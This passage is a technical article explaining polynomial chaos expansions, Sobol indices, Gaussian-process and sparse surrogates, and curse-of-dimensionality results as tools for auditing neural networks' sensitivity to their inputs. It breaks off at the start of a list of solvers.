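# Polynomial chaos and related surrogate models as tools for auditing neural networks

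## What a surrogate is and how polynomial chaos works

Polynomial chaos expansion replaces a complicated model with a polynomial, which an analyst can use to work out how the model's output varies when its inputs vary. Engineers developed it for problems in solid mechanics and fluid flow. People who audit neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters adjusted in training rather than from written rules) have similar needs. They want to know how a network's output behaves on average, which inputs affect it most, and how often it falls in a region they have declared unacceptable.

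None of these questions can be answered until someone specifies which inputs the network will receive, and how often. An image classifier that rarely errs in daylight may err constantly at dusk, and its failure rate over a year would then depend on how many of the year's pictures were taken at dusk. Engineers handle the same problem by treating the inputs as random. *Surrogate modeling for uncertainty quantification in nonlinear dynamics* (Marelli, Schär and Sudret, 2025) describes how. A simulation's inputs include dimensions, material properties and loads. Nobody knows these exactly, so the analyst gives them a probability distribution based on expert knowledge, data or both. This makes the output random too, and the auditor's questions become questions about its mean and variance, how much each input contributes to that variance, and the probability that the output crosses a threshold.

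The direct way to answer these questions is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many inputs from the distribution, runs the model on each, and tabulates the outputs. This works for almost any model but takes many runs. Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, put the usual requirement at thousands to millions of samples, in a field where a single run can last hours, days or weeks. Analysts therefore use a surrogate, a fast formula that stands in for the slow model. They run the real model on a manageable set of inputs, fit the formula to the results, and use the formula for the rest of the analysis.

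A surrogate saves less time for a trained network than for a simulation of an artery wall, because the network usually runs much faster. It can still save money when each query to a large model is charged for. For an auditor, the stronger appeal is that a surrogate can be easier to read. A network is already a formula, but it has so many parameters that nobody can tell which inputs matter by reading it, as they could with a polynomial of a dozen terms.

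### Building the expansion

Polynomial chaos starts from the input distribution, which is the probability distribution over the inputs the auditor wants answers about. If a camera's tilt is equally likely to be anywhere within ten degrees of level, its distribution is uniform, and the analyst rescales it to run from −1 to 1. The textbook version assumes that the inputs are independent. If they are not, the analyst first transforms them into independent ones, as *Polynomial meta-models with canonical low-rank approximations* (Konakli and Sudret, 2015) describes. Commercial packages automate some of this. For example, COMSOL's *Surrogate Models* documents a routine that converts any input with an unusual distribution into a uniform one before fitting. An auditor who sets the inputs personally, as in a designed experiment, can choose them independently.

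Next comes a family of polynomials to match the distribution. Write E[·] for the average under the input distribution. The polynomials ψ₀, ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on are orthonormal if

E[ψⱼψₖ] = 0 when j and k differ, and E[ψₖ²] = 1.

Such polynomials behave like perpendicular axes of unit length. Each one picks up a component of the audited model's output that the others leave untouched. Which polynomials have this property depends on the distribution:

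- For a Gaussian input with mean 0 and variance 1 they are the Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, x, (x² − 1)/√2.
- For an input uniform on [−1, 1] they are the Legendre polynomials, which begin 1, √3·x, (√5/2)(3x² − 1). The factor √3 is there because x² averages 1/3 over that interval, so that 3x² averages 1.
- For an input that is +1 or −1 with equal chance they are just 1 and x. Since x² always equals 1, higher powers add nothing.

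Xiu and Karniadakis (2002), in *The Wiener–Askey Polynomial Chaos for Stochastic Differential Equations*, listed the matching polynomial family for each of eight common distributions. The two-valued input is the smallest case of the binomial distribution, whose matching family is the Krawtchouk polynomials. When Xiu and Karniadakis used a mismatched family, the expansion still converged to the right answer but clearly more slowly, so a poor choice of family requires extra terms.

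With several independent inputs, the analyst multiplies one-variable polynomials together, and the products are also orthonormal. For inputs that are each +1 or −1, the basis therefore consists of products of distinct inputs: the constant 1, single inputs (x₁, x₂, …), pairs (x₁x₂, …), triples, and so on. This basis suits any audit in which each input is either on or off, such as whether a document includes a given sentence.

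For continuous inputs, the full list of products is infinite, so the analyst has to cut it off, usually by capping the total degree, which is the sum of the powers in a term. For two inputs a and b and a cap of 2, *Comparison of surrogate-based uncertainty quantification methods for computationally expensive simulators* (Owen, Challenor and colleagues, 2015) lists the six remaining terms: the constant, a term of degree one in each input, a term of degree two in each, and one product of both. The number of terms grows steeply as inputs are added, and some methods keep only the terms that matter. For switches, a term's degree equals the number of inputs in it, so a cap of 2 allows pairs of inputs to act jointly but excludes triples.

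What remains is a sum with unknown weights,

f(x) ≈ c₀ψ₀(x) + c₁ψ₁(x) + c₂ψ₂(x) + …,

and the analyst can find the weights in two ways. Projection uses orthonormality directly. Multiply both sides by ψₖ and average over the inputs: every term on the right vanishes except the one with cₖ, which leaves cₖ = E[f·ψₖ]. That average is an integral over all possible inputs, and the analyst approximates it with a weighted sum of model runs at well-chosen points. Least squares takes whatever runs are available and picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared gaps between the formula and the model as small as possible. In matrix form, if Ψ holds the value of each polynomial at each run and y holds the model's outputs, the answer is (ΨᵀΨ)⁻¹Ψᵀy.

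Least squares needs at least as many runs as terms, and in practice more. *Sparse Polynomial Chaos Expansions* (Lüthen, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) gives two to three runs per term as the rule of thumb. Owen and colleagues modelled the exchange of heat, water and carbon between land and air with four varying inputs, and fitted expansions with exactly as many runs as terms. Increasing both numbers together did not reliably improve the fit, and the expansion with 35 terms and 35 runs was conspicuously bad. Using twice as many runs as terms mostly fixed these problems.

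Both recipes treat the model as a closed box that takes inputs and returns outputs. An auditor who can only run the network this way has query access. An auditor who can read the network's parameters has weight access, and can in principle derive the coefficients from them without running the network. Owen and colleagues describe a similar distinction in engineering between "intrusive" methods, which rework the equations inside a simulator to solve for the coefficients, and "non-intrusive" methods, which need only repeated runs. Non-intrusive methods work on old code that nobody wants to modify, and they are the only kind an outsider can use on a network behind a company's interface.

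### From coefficients to mean, variance and Sobol indices

Any curve-fitting method would give the auditor a cheap formula to sample from. The reason to insist on orthonormal polynomials is that several answers then need no sampling. The constant polynomial is ψ₀ = 1, and every other ψₖ is perpendicular to it, which means that every other ψₖ averages zero. The mean of the expansion is therefore c₀. For the variance, square the rest of the sum and average. Each product of two different polynomials averages zero and each square averages one, so all the cross-terms drop out:

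variance = c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …

The variance thus splits into separate pieces, one for each term, and each term involves a known set of inputs. Grouping the pieces by inputs gives the Sobol indices, which are shares of the output's variance. For any group u of inputs,

S(u) = (sum of cₖ² over terms that contain exactly the inputs in u) ÷ (sum of cₖ² over all terms except the constant).

When u is a single input, S(u) is the share of variance that this input produces on its own. When u has two or more members, S(u) is the share due to their interaction, the part of the output that no sum of separate effects can reproduce. The indices S(u) sum to 1. An input's total index is the sum of S(u) over every u that contains it, so the total indices can sum to more than 1.

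*Deep Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (Exenberger, Ranftl and Peharz, 2026) gives the general definition of the Sobol index for a single input, which doesn't involve polynomials. For each value of that input, the output is averaged over all the other inputs. The index is the variance of this average as the input changes, divided by the variance of the output. Estimating it by Monte Carlo takes many runs because it requires averages within averages. With a polynomial chaos expansion, it can be computed by squaring and adding coefficients.

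### A worked example

Take a model with two inputs,

f = 1 + 2a + b + 3ab,

where a and b are independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. The Legendre polynomials apply, and the model is already a polynomial, so the task is to rewrite each piece in orthonormal form. The piece 2a equals (2/√3) times √3·a, which makes its coefficient 2/√3. Projection gives the same number: E[f·√3·a] = √3·2·E[a²] = 2√3/3 = 2/√3, because everything else in f averages out against a. The piece 3ab equals √3·a times √3·b exactly, so its coefficient is 1.

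| Part of the output | Orthonormal polynomial | Coefficient | Coefficient squared | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | (gives the mean) | – |
| a alone | √3·a | 2/√3 ≈ 1.155 | 4/3 | 0.5 |
| b alone | √3·b | 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 | 1/3 | 0.125 |
| a and b jointly | 3ab | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |

The mean is 1 and the variance is 4/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 8/3. Half of the variance comes from a alone, an eighth from b alone, and three eighths from the interaction. The total index of a is 0.875 and that of b is 0.5. An auditor who varied one input at a time while holding the other at zero would see b have very little effect and miss that it matters a good deal once a moves away from zero. The general definition agrees with the table. Holding a fixed and averaging over b gives 1 + 2a, whose variance is 4/3, half of 8/3.

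If the inputs are instead switches that are +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the formula stays the same, the basis is 1, a, b and ab, the coefficients are 1, 2, 1 and 3, and the variance is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. The share of a drops to 0.29, the share of b drops to 0.07, and the interaction rises to 0.64. A Sobol index depends on both the model and the input distribution, so an audit that reports the index without the distribution is incomplete. The switches also make projection easy to do by hand, because four runs cover every case. The outputs are 7 for a = b = 1, −1 for a = 1 and b = −1, −3 for a = −1 and b = 1, and 1 for a = b = −1. Multiplying each output by the value of ab and averaging gives the coefficient of ab, (7 + 1 + 3 + 1)/4 = 3.

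The mean and variance do not determine how often the model fails. If the inputs are again uniform and any output above 5 counts as a failure, a Gaussian variable with mean 1 and variance 8/3 would fail about 0.7% of the time. The true failure probability of f is about 2.8%, four times as high, because the interaction pushes the output up sharply in the corner where both inputs are large. To estimate this probability, the auditor has to sample the surrogate, which takes little compute, but the estimate is only as accurate as the surrogate is in that corner.

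The usual summary of a surrogate's quality is R², the share of the audited model's output variance that the surrogate reproduces on inputs that played no part in the fitting:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error on fresh inputs) ÷ (variance of the model's output on those inputs).

Konakli and Sudret use the fraction on the right, which they call the relative generalisation error. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and an R² of 0 means that the formula does no better than always predicting the mean. Suppose the auditor of f had capped the total degree at 1. The best surrogate would then be 1 + 2a + b, with an R² of 0.625. Its Sobol indices would be 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b, with no interaction, and because it never rises above 4, it would give a failure probability of zero. Sobol indices computed from an expansion describe the network only to the extent that the expansion fits it.

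### Where the method came from

The mathematics is much older than its use on computer models. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Wiener-Itô decomposition*, Norbert Wiener proved in 1938 that functions of Gaussian randomness with finite variance split into orthogonal pieces. He called the pieces homogeneous chaos, a name unrelated to the later theory of chaotic systems. In 1991 Ghanem and Spanos brought the idea to engineering in a monograph on systems with random parameters, using Gaussian variables and Hermite polynomials. Xiu and Karniadakis extended it to the other standard distributions in 2002. In *Global sensitivity analysis using polynomial chaos expansions* (2008), Sudret computed Sobol indices from the expansion's coefficients on problems with up to eight inputs, using between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computation Monte Carlo usually needs. A year later *Polynomial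 chaos expansion for sensitivity analysis* (2009) put the practical limit at perhaps 10 to 20 inputs, even for smooth models, and warned that outputs that are not smooth cause trouble. This matters for neural networks because a classifier's final label jumps from one value to another. The numerical score behind the label is better to fit because it usually changes gradually.

### Gaussian processes and low-rank surrogates

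The Gaussian process, also known as kriging after its origins in geostatistics, is a long-standing alternative to polynomial chaos. The analyst treats the unknown model as a random function whose values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated. The prediction at a new input depends most on the nearest runs and comes with a variance that grows with distance from them. This built-in measure of uncertainty is the method's main attraction. A polynomial chaos expansion with fixed coefficients returns a single number with no measure of uncertainty, as *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out, though an analyst can add one by treating the coefficients as uncertain. However, fitting a Gaussian process exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs multiplies the work by eight. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate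 Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, judge that polynomial chaos and similar methods often need less computation and are typically about as accurate.

Direct comparisons have not shown either method to be better in general. Owen and colleagues tested both on the land-surface model and on a flight controller for the Vega launch rocket, and checked each surrogate against 1,000 new runs. Gaussian processes were more accurate when there were only as many runs as terms in the expansion. With twice as many runs, the two were about equally accurate, and on regular grids of points the expansions tended to be at least as accurate. With few runs of the land-surface model, the Gaussian processes gave narrow error bars around wrong estimates of how often the output would be extreme. *Polynomial-Chaos-based Kriging* (Schöbi, Sudret and Wiart, 2015) combines the two methods in one surrogate.

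Low-rank tensor surrogates use the same one-variable polynomials but write the output as a sum of a few products, each with one factor per input, instead of giving every product of polynomials its own coefficient. The worked example above needs two such products, (1 + 2a) and (1 + 3a)·b. With more inputs, this form can need far fewer coefficients. For ten inputs with powers up to 3 in each, Konakli and Sudret count 1,048,576 unknown coefficients in an expansion that keeps every combination, against 40 for each product in the low-rank form. They also compared low-rank surrogates with expansions that keep only selected terms, on a truss, a building frame and a heat-conduction problem. The low-rank surrogates had smaller errors with few runs and predicted extreme outputs better, but the expansions improved faster as runs were added.

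Neural networks can also serve as surrogates, and they often fit better than a classical expansion when there are very many inputs. But they are much less useful for an audit because, as Exenberger and colleagues note, their Sobol indices again require Monte Carlo estimates, which are often imprecise. Low-rank surrogates do better in this respect. *Global sensitivity analysis using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016) computed Sobol indices from them, and in the cases it examined, these tended to converge to the correct values with fewer runs. However, each low-rank product mixes single effects with interactions of every order, so the indices take a further calculation. An orthonormal expansion has separate coefficients for each interaction, so an auditor can look them up directly.

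## Why the cost grows with the number of inputs

An orthonormal expansion is easy to read because its coefficients are separate, but estimating each one takes a lot of computation because their number grows quickly as inputs are added. This kind of growth, especially when it is exponential, is called the "curse of dimensionality".

### Counting the terms

A term in the expansion assigns a power to each of the d inputs, and the powers may add up to at most p. Choosing a term is therefore like distributing p units of power among d + 1 boxes, one for each input and one for the units left unused. The number of ways to do it, which includes the constant term, is

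(d + p)! / (d! p!).

| Inputs (d) | Cap on total degree (p) | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 35 |
| 100 | 3 | 176,851 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 501,501 |
| 150,528 | 2 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |

The last row is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Least squares usually needs two to three runs per term, so 100 inputs with a cap of 3 would need roughly 350,000 to 530,000 runs. The image would need more than 20 billion, and the surrogate would still omit every effect that involves three pixel values at once.

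The number of runs grows even faster with projection on a regular grid. Savin, Resmini and Peter (2015), in *Sparse polynomial surrogates for aerodynamic computations with random inputs*, put it at Nᵈ for d inputs with N values each. Their problem, the air flow around a wing section, had three uncertain inputs, so a full grid was conceivable. A grid for 100 inputs with three values each would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ points.

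If the cap on interaction order stays fixed, the number of terms grows only as a power of the number of inputs. With a cap of 2, doubling the inputs roughly quadruples the terms. Without a cap, the growth is exponential. An expansion in twenty on/off switches has 211 terms with a cap of 2 and 1,048,576 with no cap. Sparse regression helps by keeping only a few of the candidate terms, but *A survey of unsupervised learning methods for high-dimensional uncertainty quantification* (Kontolati, Loukrezis and colleagues, 2022) still called expansions in very many inputs an unresolved issue.

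### Smoothness is not enough

For some very broad classes of functions, mathematicians have shown that replacing polynomials with a cleverer formula would not reduce the number of runs needed. They fix a class that contains the unknown function, choose a measure of error, and work out how many measurements the best possible method needs for the hardest function in the class.

*Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable* (Novak and Woźniakowski, 2009) proves that the number of measurements needed to approximate even very smooth functions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, d. The result covers functions on the unit cube, where every input runs from 0 to 1, that can be differentiated any number of times and whose values and derivatives all stay between −1 and 1. The method may measure the function's value at a point, its average, or any other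 linear quantity, and may choose each measurement based on earlier ones. The error is the largest gap between surrogate and function anywhere in the cube. With fewer than 2^⌊d/2⌋ measurements (⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down), the worst-case error is 1, the same as for a surrogate that returns zero everywhere and uses no measurements. For 100 inputs, the threshold is about 10¹⁵ measurements.

The proof uses weighted sums of products of distinct inputs, the same products that form the basis for switches. There are 2ᵈ such products, so each sum has 2ᵈ free coefficients. If a method takes fewer than 2ᵈ measurements, requiring them all to be zero gives fewer equations than unknowns, so some nonzero function satisfies them. We can scale this function so that its largest absolute value is 1. The function and its negative yield identical measurements, so the method must return the same surrogate for both.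 But the two functions differ by 2 at the peak, so the surrogate is wrong by at least 1 for one of them.

We still need to check that the function belongs to the class. It is linear in each input, and the slope of a line is no larger in size than the line's largest absolute value on an interval of length 2. Inputs in the unit cube range over intervals of length 1, so Novak and Woźniakowski replaced each input with a sum of two inputs, which ranges from 0 to 2. Because each sum uses two of the d inputs, the exponent is d/2 instead of d.

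For any fixed number of inputs, the error in this problem eventually falls faster than any power of 1/n, where n is the number of measurements. But the number of measurements needed before this fast decline starts grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the rate of convergence alone is a misleading measure of the problem's difficulty.

Measuring the error as an average over inputs does not help with a class this broad. Novak and Woźniakowski extended the result to average errors, with the bounds on the derivatives also taken as averages. Suppose a model has 30 on/off inputs and returns +1 or −1 with no pattern. Querying one combination gives no information about the others, so the best guess for each of those is 0, with a squared error of 1. Halving the average squared error would require querying half of the combinations, which is over 500 million queries.

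### Why Monte Carlo averages escape

An auditor may want only the average output, which is a single number. For deterministic methods, this can be just as hard. Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2012), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions*, considered functions whose partial derivatives up to order r are all bounded by 1. They proved that a deterministic method needs at least

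c(1 − ε)·d^(d/(2r+3))

function values to guarantee an error of at most ε in the average, where c depends only on r. This grows faster than any exponential in d.

Their proof constructs a "fooling function" that is zero in a small ball around each query point and rises to 1 away from the balls. In many dimensions, the balls fill almost none of the unit cube. In 100 dimensions, even a ball whose radius equals the cube's side has a volume of only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The function is therefore close to 1 almost everywhere, yet every query returns zero, as it would for the function's negative. To make the function smooth, Hinrichs and colleagues repeatedly replaced its value at each point with its average over a small surrounding ball. Each round adds one order of smoothness, and the balls around the query points are wide enough to keep the values there at zero. In *The Curse of Dimensionality for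 Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II*, Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2013) also proved the curse for some classes of infinitely differentiable functions, if the bounds on successive derivatives are loose enough.

Monte Carlo simulation avoids this problem because it draws its query points at random after the function is fixed, so nobody can place the zeros where the queries will fall. Its typical error for n runs is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the output, and this formula does not include d. If the output lies between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5, so 10,000 runs give a standard error of at most 0.005, whether the model has 3 inputs or 150,528. This guarantee is weaker than a deterministic one because it holds on average over the random draws. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension* also notes that many intractable problems remain intractable with randomised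 methods.

A full surrogate is harder because it requires estimating many averages at once, one for each coefficient cₖ = E[f·ψₖ]. With n Monte Carlo runs, the expected squared error of each estimate is at most E[f²]/n for switches, because ψₖ² is always 1. The basis is orthonormal, so the squared errors of the coefficients add up, and an expansion with P terms has a total expected error of nearly P·E[f²]/n. To keep this total to 1% of E[f²], an auditor needs at most 100 runs for a single coefficient such as the mean, but about 50 million for the 500,501 terms of an expansion in 1,000 switches and their pairs. Least squares can do much better when the expansion fits the model closely, but it still needs at least one run per term unless the analyst assumes that most coefficients are negligible.

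### Spikes that queries miss

Neural networks are a narrower class than smooth functions, so these theorems leave open whether a network might be easier to approximate. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, studied networks built from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The learner knows the number of layers, their width and a bound c on the size of the parameters, and can query the network at any points it likes. For d inputs, L layers of width at most 3d and a largest allowed gap of 1/1024, it needs at least

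2ᵈ · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

queries. With 15 inputs, 7 layers and c = 2, this comes to about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

The argument again uses a function that the queries cannot detect. Networks of this size can produce a narrow spike at any chosen place and zero everywhere else. If the spike is narrow enough for the number of queries, it can fit between the queried points, and the learner then cannot distinguish the network from one that always returns zero. Choosing the points adaptively or at random does not help, because any set of that many queries misses at least half of the candidate positions.

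If the learner only has to be right on average, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with d, according to standard results in learning theory cited by Berner and colleagues. A very narrow spike in many dimensions occupies almost no volume, so missing it adds little to the mean squared error. Requiring only a small average error did not help with the smooth functions above, but networks of a fixed size form a much smaller class because their number of parameters is limited. However, the method behind this guarantee fits another network of the same kind, which may be computationally infeasible. The guarantee does not imply that a short polynomial would also fit.

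Even with one input, a network's largest error can be far greater than its average error. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve, and its average error was 0.0028 while its largest was 0.19. They also trained networks to imitate other networks with one or three inputs, and the largest errors there came from spikes that the samples had missed.

The theorem applies to the hardest network in the class, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical networks are nearly as hard. It also bounds only the number of queries, so it does not limit an auditor who can read the weights. But an auditor with only query access cannot use a high R² to rule out a small region where the network behaves quite differently, which matters most when failures are rare.

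### When polynomials escape the curse

*Learning Non-Parametric Basis Independent Models from Point Queries via Low-Rank Methods* (2013) observes that many functions that arise in practice have structure beyond smoothness. Its example is a function that varies along only a few directions in the input space. Active subspaces are based on the same idea.

A model also has structure when some inputs matter more than others. The functions in Novak and Woźniakowski's proof can depend equally on every input, but in many models a few inputs dominate. Suppose the output is a sum of separate effects and each input has half the effect of the one before. The inputs after the tenth then account for about one millionth of the variance, whether there are 20 inputs or 20 million, so an expansion can leave them out with almost no loss of accuracy.

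Approximation theorists obtain stronger results by adding a smoothness condition. A function is analytic if it equals its own Taylor series near every point, which is stricter than being infinitely differentiable. Cohen, DeVore and Schwab studied equations whose solutions depend analytically on many uncertain parameters, such as those for heat flow through a material. Let bⱼ measure the influence of parameter j, and suppose that the sum of bⱼ^q is finite for some q below 1. The root-mean-square error of the best polynomial with n terms then falls at least as fast as n^−(1/q − 1/2), however many parameters there are. For q = 1/2, ten times as many terms reduce the error about thirtyfold. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and colleagues later showed that sparse regression on random runs can come close to such rates. *Hyperbolic cross approximation in infinite dimensions* (2015) also gives conditions of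 this type under which problems with infinitely many inputs become tractable.

ReLU networks do not meet the analytic condition, because each unit has a kink where its input crosses zero. Networks with smooth units can meet it, but they may still bend so sharply that the fast rate appears too late to be useful. For trained networks, the more practical question is how many inputs act jointly, which can be measured.

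### Measuring how many inputs act jointly

The variance shares S(u) add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities. Pick a group of inputs u with probability S(u). The average size of the group is the mean dimension,

ν = sum over u of |u|·S(u),

where |u| is the number of inputs in u. It is 1 for a model with no interactions and d for a model that is purely a d-way interaction. Effective dimension usually means a high percentile of the same distribution. Hoyt and Owen (2019), in *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions*, give the 99th as an example, and note that it is harder to determine than the mean. For 1 + 2a + b + 3ab with uniform inputs, the mean dimension is 0.5 + 0.125 + 2 × 0.375 = 1.375 and the effective dimension is 2.

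None of this depends on polynomials. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) gives a formula for each interaction in terms of averages with some inputs held fixed. For two inputs it reads

E[f | a, b] − E[f | a] − E[f | b] + E[f],

where E[f | a] is the average output at a given value of a. In the example this is f − (1 + 2a) − (1 + b) + 1 = 3ab, as it should be.

With d inputs there are 2ᵈ − 1 groups, but the mean dimension also equals the sum of the d total indices, because a group of three inputs is counted in three of them. To estimate a total index by Monte Carlo, the analyst runs the model on a random input, redraws one coordinate, and runs it again. The index is the average squared change in the output, divided by twice the output's variance. The first run can be reused for every coordinate, so N repetitions for all d inputs take about N(d + 1) runs. The number of runs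 therefore grows in proportion to d rather than exponentially.

In *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, Hoyt and Owen (2020) studied a network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels with 98.5% accuracy. They estimated the mean dimension ν of the ten scores, one per digit, that the network computes just before turning them into probabilities. Under 13 different input distributions, the estimates were always between 1.35 and 1.92. Since every group has at least one member, groups of k or more inputs can account for at most (ν − 1)/(k − 1) of the variance. With ν = 1.92, interactions among 100 or more pixels account for less than 1% of the variance.

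The final probabilities had higher mean dimensions than the scores, from 2.83 to 36.12 when Hoyt and Owen drew pixel values from real images. The last step, softmax, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which turns sums into products and so creates interactions. It is therefore much easier for an auditor to fit a surrogate to the scores than to the probabilities. For artificial pixel distributions, two of the estimates for the digit 1 exceeded 784, the number of pixels, which is the highest mean dimension possible. These estimates were unreliable because they involved dividing by the variance of that digit's probability, which was tiny.

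Larger networks on harder images involve more interaction between inputs. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) compared classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each classifier's output was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class.

| Network | Mean dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|
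| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.55% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.58% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.18% |

Mean dimension rose during training and then levelled off. In a separate comparison of ResNets, it rose from 6.14 with 18 layers to 8.06 with 101, then fell to 7.80 with 152. The nonlinear units caused the interactions. Untrained networks with 200 inputs had a mean dimension of 1.86 with ReLU units and 1.05 with the smoother hyperbolic tangent.

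All these values are much smaller than the number of inputs, but a short expansion may still fit poorly. With 784 inputs, a cap of 2 still leaves 308,505 terms. A mean near 8 could come from many interactions of about that order or from a few of much higher order, so an auditor cannot infer from it how much of the variance pairs and triples would capture.

The choice of inputs is also a problem. Hoyt and Owen drew each pixel independently, which produces speckled images unlike any real digit. Hahn and colleagues described each photograph by uncorrelated patterns that span the whole image, and varied the strength of one pattern at a time. They acknowledge that uncorrelated patterns need not be independent, so their figures are better suited to comparing networks than to planning an expansion.

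### Kinks and jumps

Mean dimension counts the inputs in an interaction, not the polynomial degree an expansion needs to represent it. Even with one input, the required degree depends heavily on how smooth the function is. The table gives the share of variance that the best polynomial misses when x is uniform on [−1, 1].

| Function | Degree up to 2 | Degree up to 4 | Degree up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
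| eˣ (smooth) | 0.0017 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |
| \|x\| (kink at 0) | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.0061 |
| sign of x (jump at 0) | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.098 |

For the smooth function, each extra power reduces the error by a large factor. With a kink, the missing share falls roughly as 1/p³, where p is the degree. With a jump, it falls only as 1/p, so reducing it to 1% takes a degree of more than 60. Raising the degree is practical with one input but not with many, since an expansion in 100 inputs has about 1.7 billion terms even when the total degree is capped at 6.

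Jumps also create interactions, much more than kinks do. Hoyt and Owen analysed functions that depend on d independent Gaussian inputs only through one weighted sum, with weights whose squares add up to 1. They proved that if the function's slope never exceeds C, the mean dimension is at most (C/σ)² regardless of the number of inputs, where σ² is the function's variance. A single ReLU unit without an offset has C = 1 and σ² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.34, so its mean dimension never exceeds 2.93. If the function jumps, no such bound exists, and the mean dimension can grow in proportion to √d. For the sign of an equally weighted sum, it is about 0.9√d, which is 9 for 100 inputs and 90 for 10,000.

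The difference comes from how the output responds when one input changes. With a kink, a small change in the sum produces a small change in the output. With a jump, the output either stays the same or flips completely, depending on the value the other inputs give the sum. A classifier's final label jumps in this way, so an expansion fitted to it would need both high powers and high-order interactions. The scores behind the label have kinks but no jumps, but they can be steep, and a large C makes the upper bound of (C/σ)² too high to be of much use.

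## Sparse, adaptive and reduced expansions

An expansion in 100 inputs with a total degree of at most 4 has about 4.6 million terms. In many engineering models nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, so an analyst who knew which terms mattered could fit the expansion with far fewer model runs. Sparse methods try to find those terms from the runs. They rely on the sparsity-of-effects principle, a rule of thumb that single inputs and low-order interactions dominate most physical models. The principle may not hold for neural networks, so an auditor has to check on fresh inputs whether a sparse expansion fits.

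Lüthen and colleagues published a benchmark with their 2021 survey, comparing many of these methods on 11 test models. An analyst must choose which terms to consider, which regression routine (or "solver") selects among them, and which inputs to run the model on.

### Choosing the candidate terms

A cap on total degree treats x₁⁴ and x₁x₂x₃x₄ alike, although the sparsity-of-effects principle suggests that the four-way interaction is much less likely to matter. Hyperbolic truncation penalises interactions. It keeps a term with powers α₁, α₂, …, α_d only if

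(α₁^q + α₂^q + … + α_d^q)^(1/q) ≤ p,

where q lies between 0 and 1. Setting q = 1 gives the ordinary cap on total degree, and smaller values exclude more interactions. With q = 1/2 and p = 4, the left side is 4 for x₁⁴ and (1 + 1)² = 4 for x₁x₂, so both stay. It is about 5.8 for x₁²x₂ and 9 for x₁x₂x₃, so both go. For 100 inputs, this reduces 4,598,126 terms to 5,351.

For on/off switches, the rule again only caps the interaction order. With q = 1/2, a product of three inputs requires p to be at least 9. Lüthen and colleagues set q = 1/2 and p to 4 or 8 for every test model with 20 or more inputs, so none of those expansions could represent a three-way interaction.

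### Fitting with fewer runs than terms

With 5,351 candidate terms and 1,000 runs, infinitely many combinations of coefficients fit the runs perfectly. Sparse regression looks for a combination that fits well and has few nonzero coefficients. There are more than 10⁵⁶ ways to choose just 20 of the 5,351 terms, so practical solvers use methods that avoid trying every subset.

Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one term at a time:

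1. Start with no terms. The residual, which is the part of the outputs still unexplained, then equals the outputs themselves.
2. Compute the correlation between the residual and each candidate term across the runs, and add the term with the strongest correlation, positive or negative.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the terms chosen so far by least squares, and subtract the result from the outputs to get a new residual.
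4. Estimate the error on unseen inputs by leaving out each run in turn and predicting it from the others. Return to step 2 until this estimate starts to rise, then keep the formula with the lowest estimate.

Suppose a model has three switches a, b and c, each +1 or −1, and its output is 3ab + 2bc. The eight candidate terms are 1, a, b, c, ab, ac, bc and abc. The auditor doesn't know the formula and has run six of the eight combinations, all except the two in which all three switches are equal. For each candidate, the auditor multiplies its value by the output in each run and adds up the results. The sums are 14 for ab, −10 for the constant and for ac, 6 for bc, and 0 for the rest. The term ab has the largest sum in magnitude, so it enters first, with a coefficient of 14/6 ≈ 2.33. After subtracting its contribution from the outputs, the auditor computes the sums again and gets 10.7 for bc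 and −5.3 for the constant and for ac, so bc enters next. Refitting both coefficients gives exactly 3 and 2, and the residual is zero.

The formula ab − 2 − 2ac fits the same six runs perfectly, but when all three switches are +1, it predicts −3 and the true output is 5. The solver found the correct formula because it happened to be shorter, and there is no reason to prefer it based on the six runs alone.

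Theory describes when such recovery is possible. If exactly s of P candidate terms have nonzero coefficients and the analyst draws the runs at random from the input distribution, the number of runs that suffices for exact recovery with high probability is proportional to

μ · s · log P.

This guarantee applies to a solver that minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The coherence μ is the largest squared value that any candidate term takes at any input. Squaring the number of candidates only doubles the number of runs, so a long candidate list requires far fewer runs than it does with least squares. For switches, μ is 1, its smallest possible value, which makes sparse regression attractive for experiments on prompts. For uniform inputs, a product of p different inputs reaches a squared value of 3^p in the corners, which is 81 for p = 4.

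The benchmark also covers four other types of solver:

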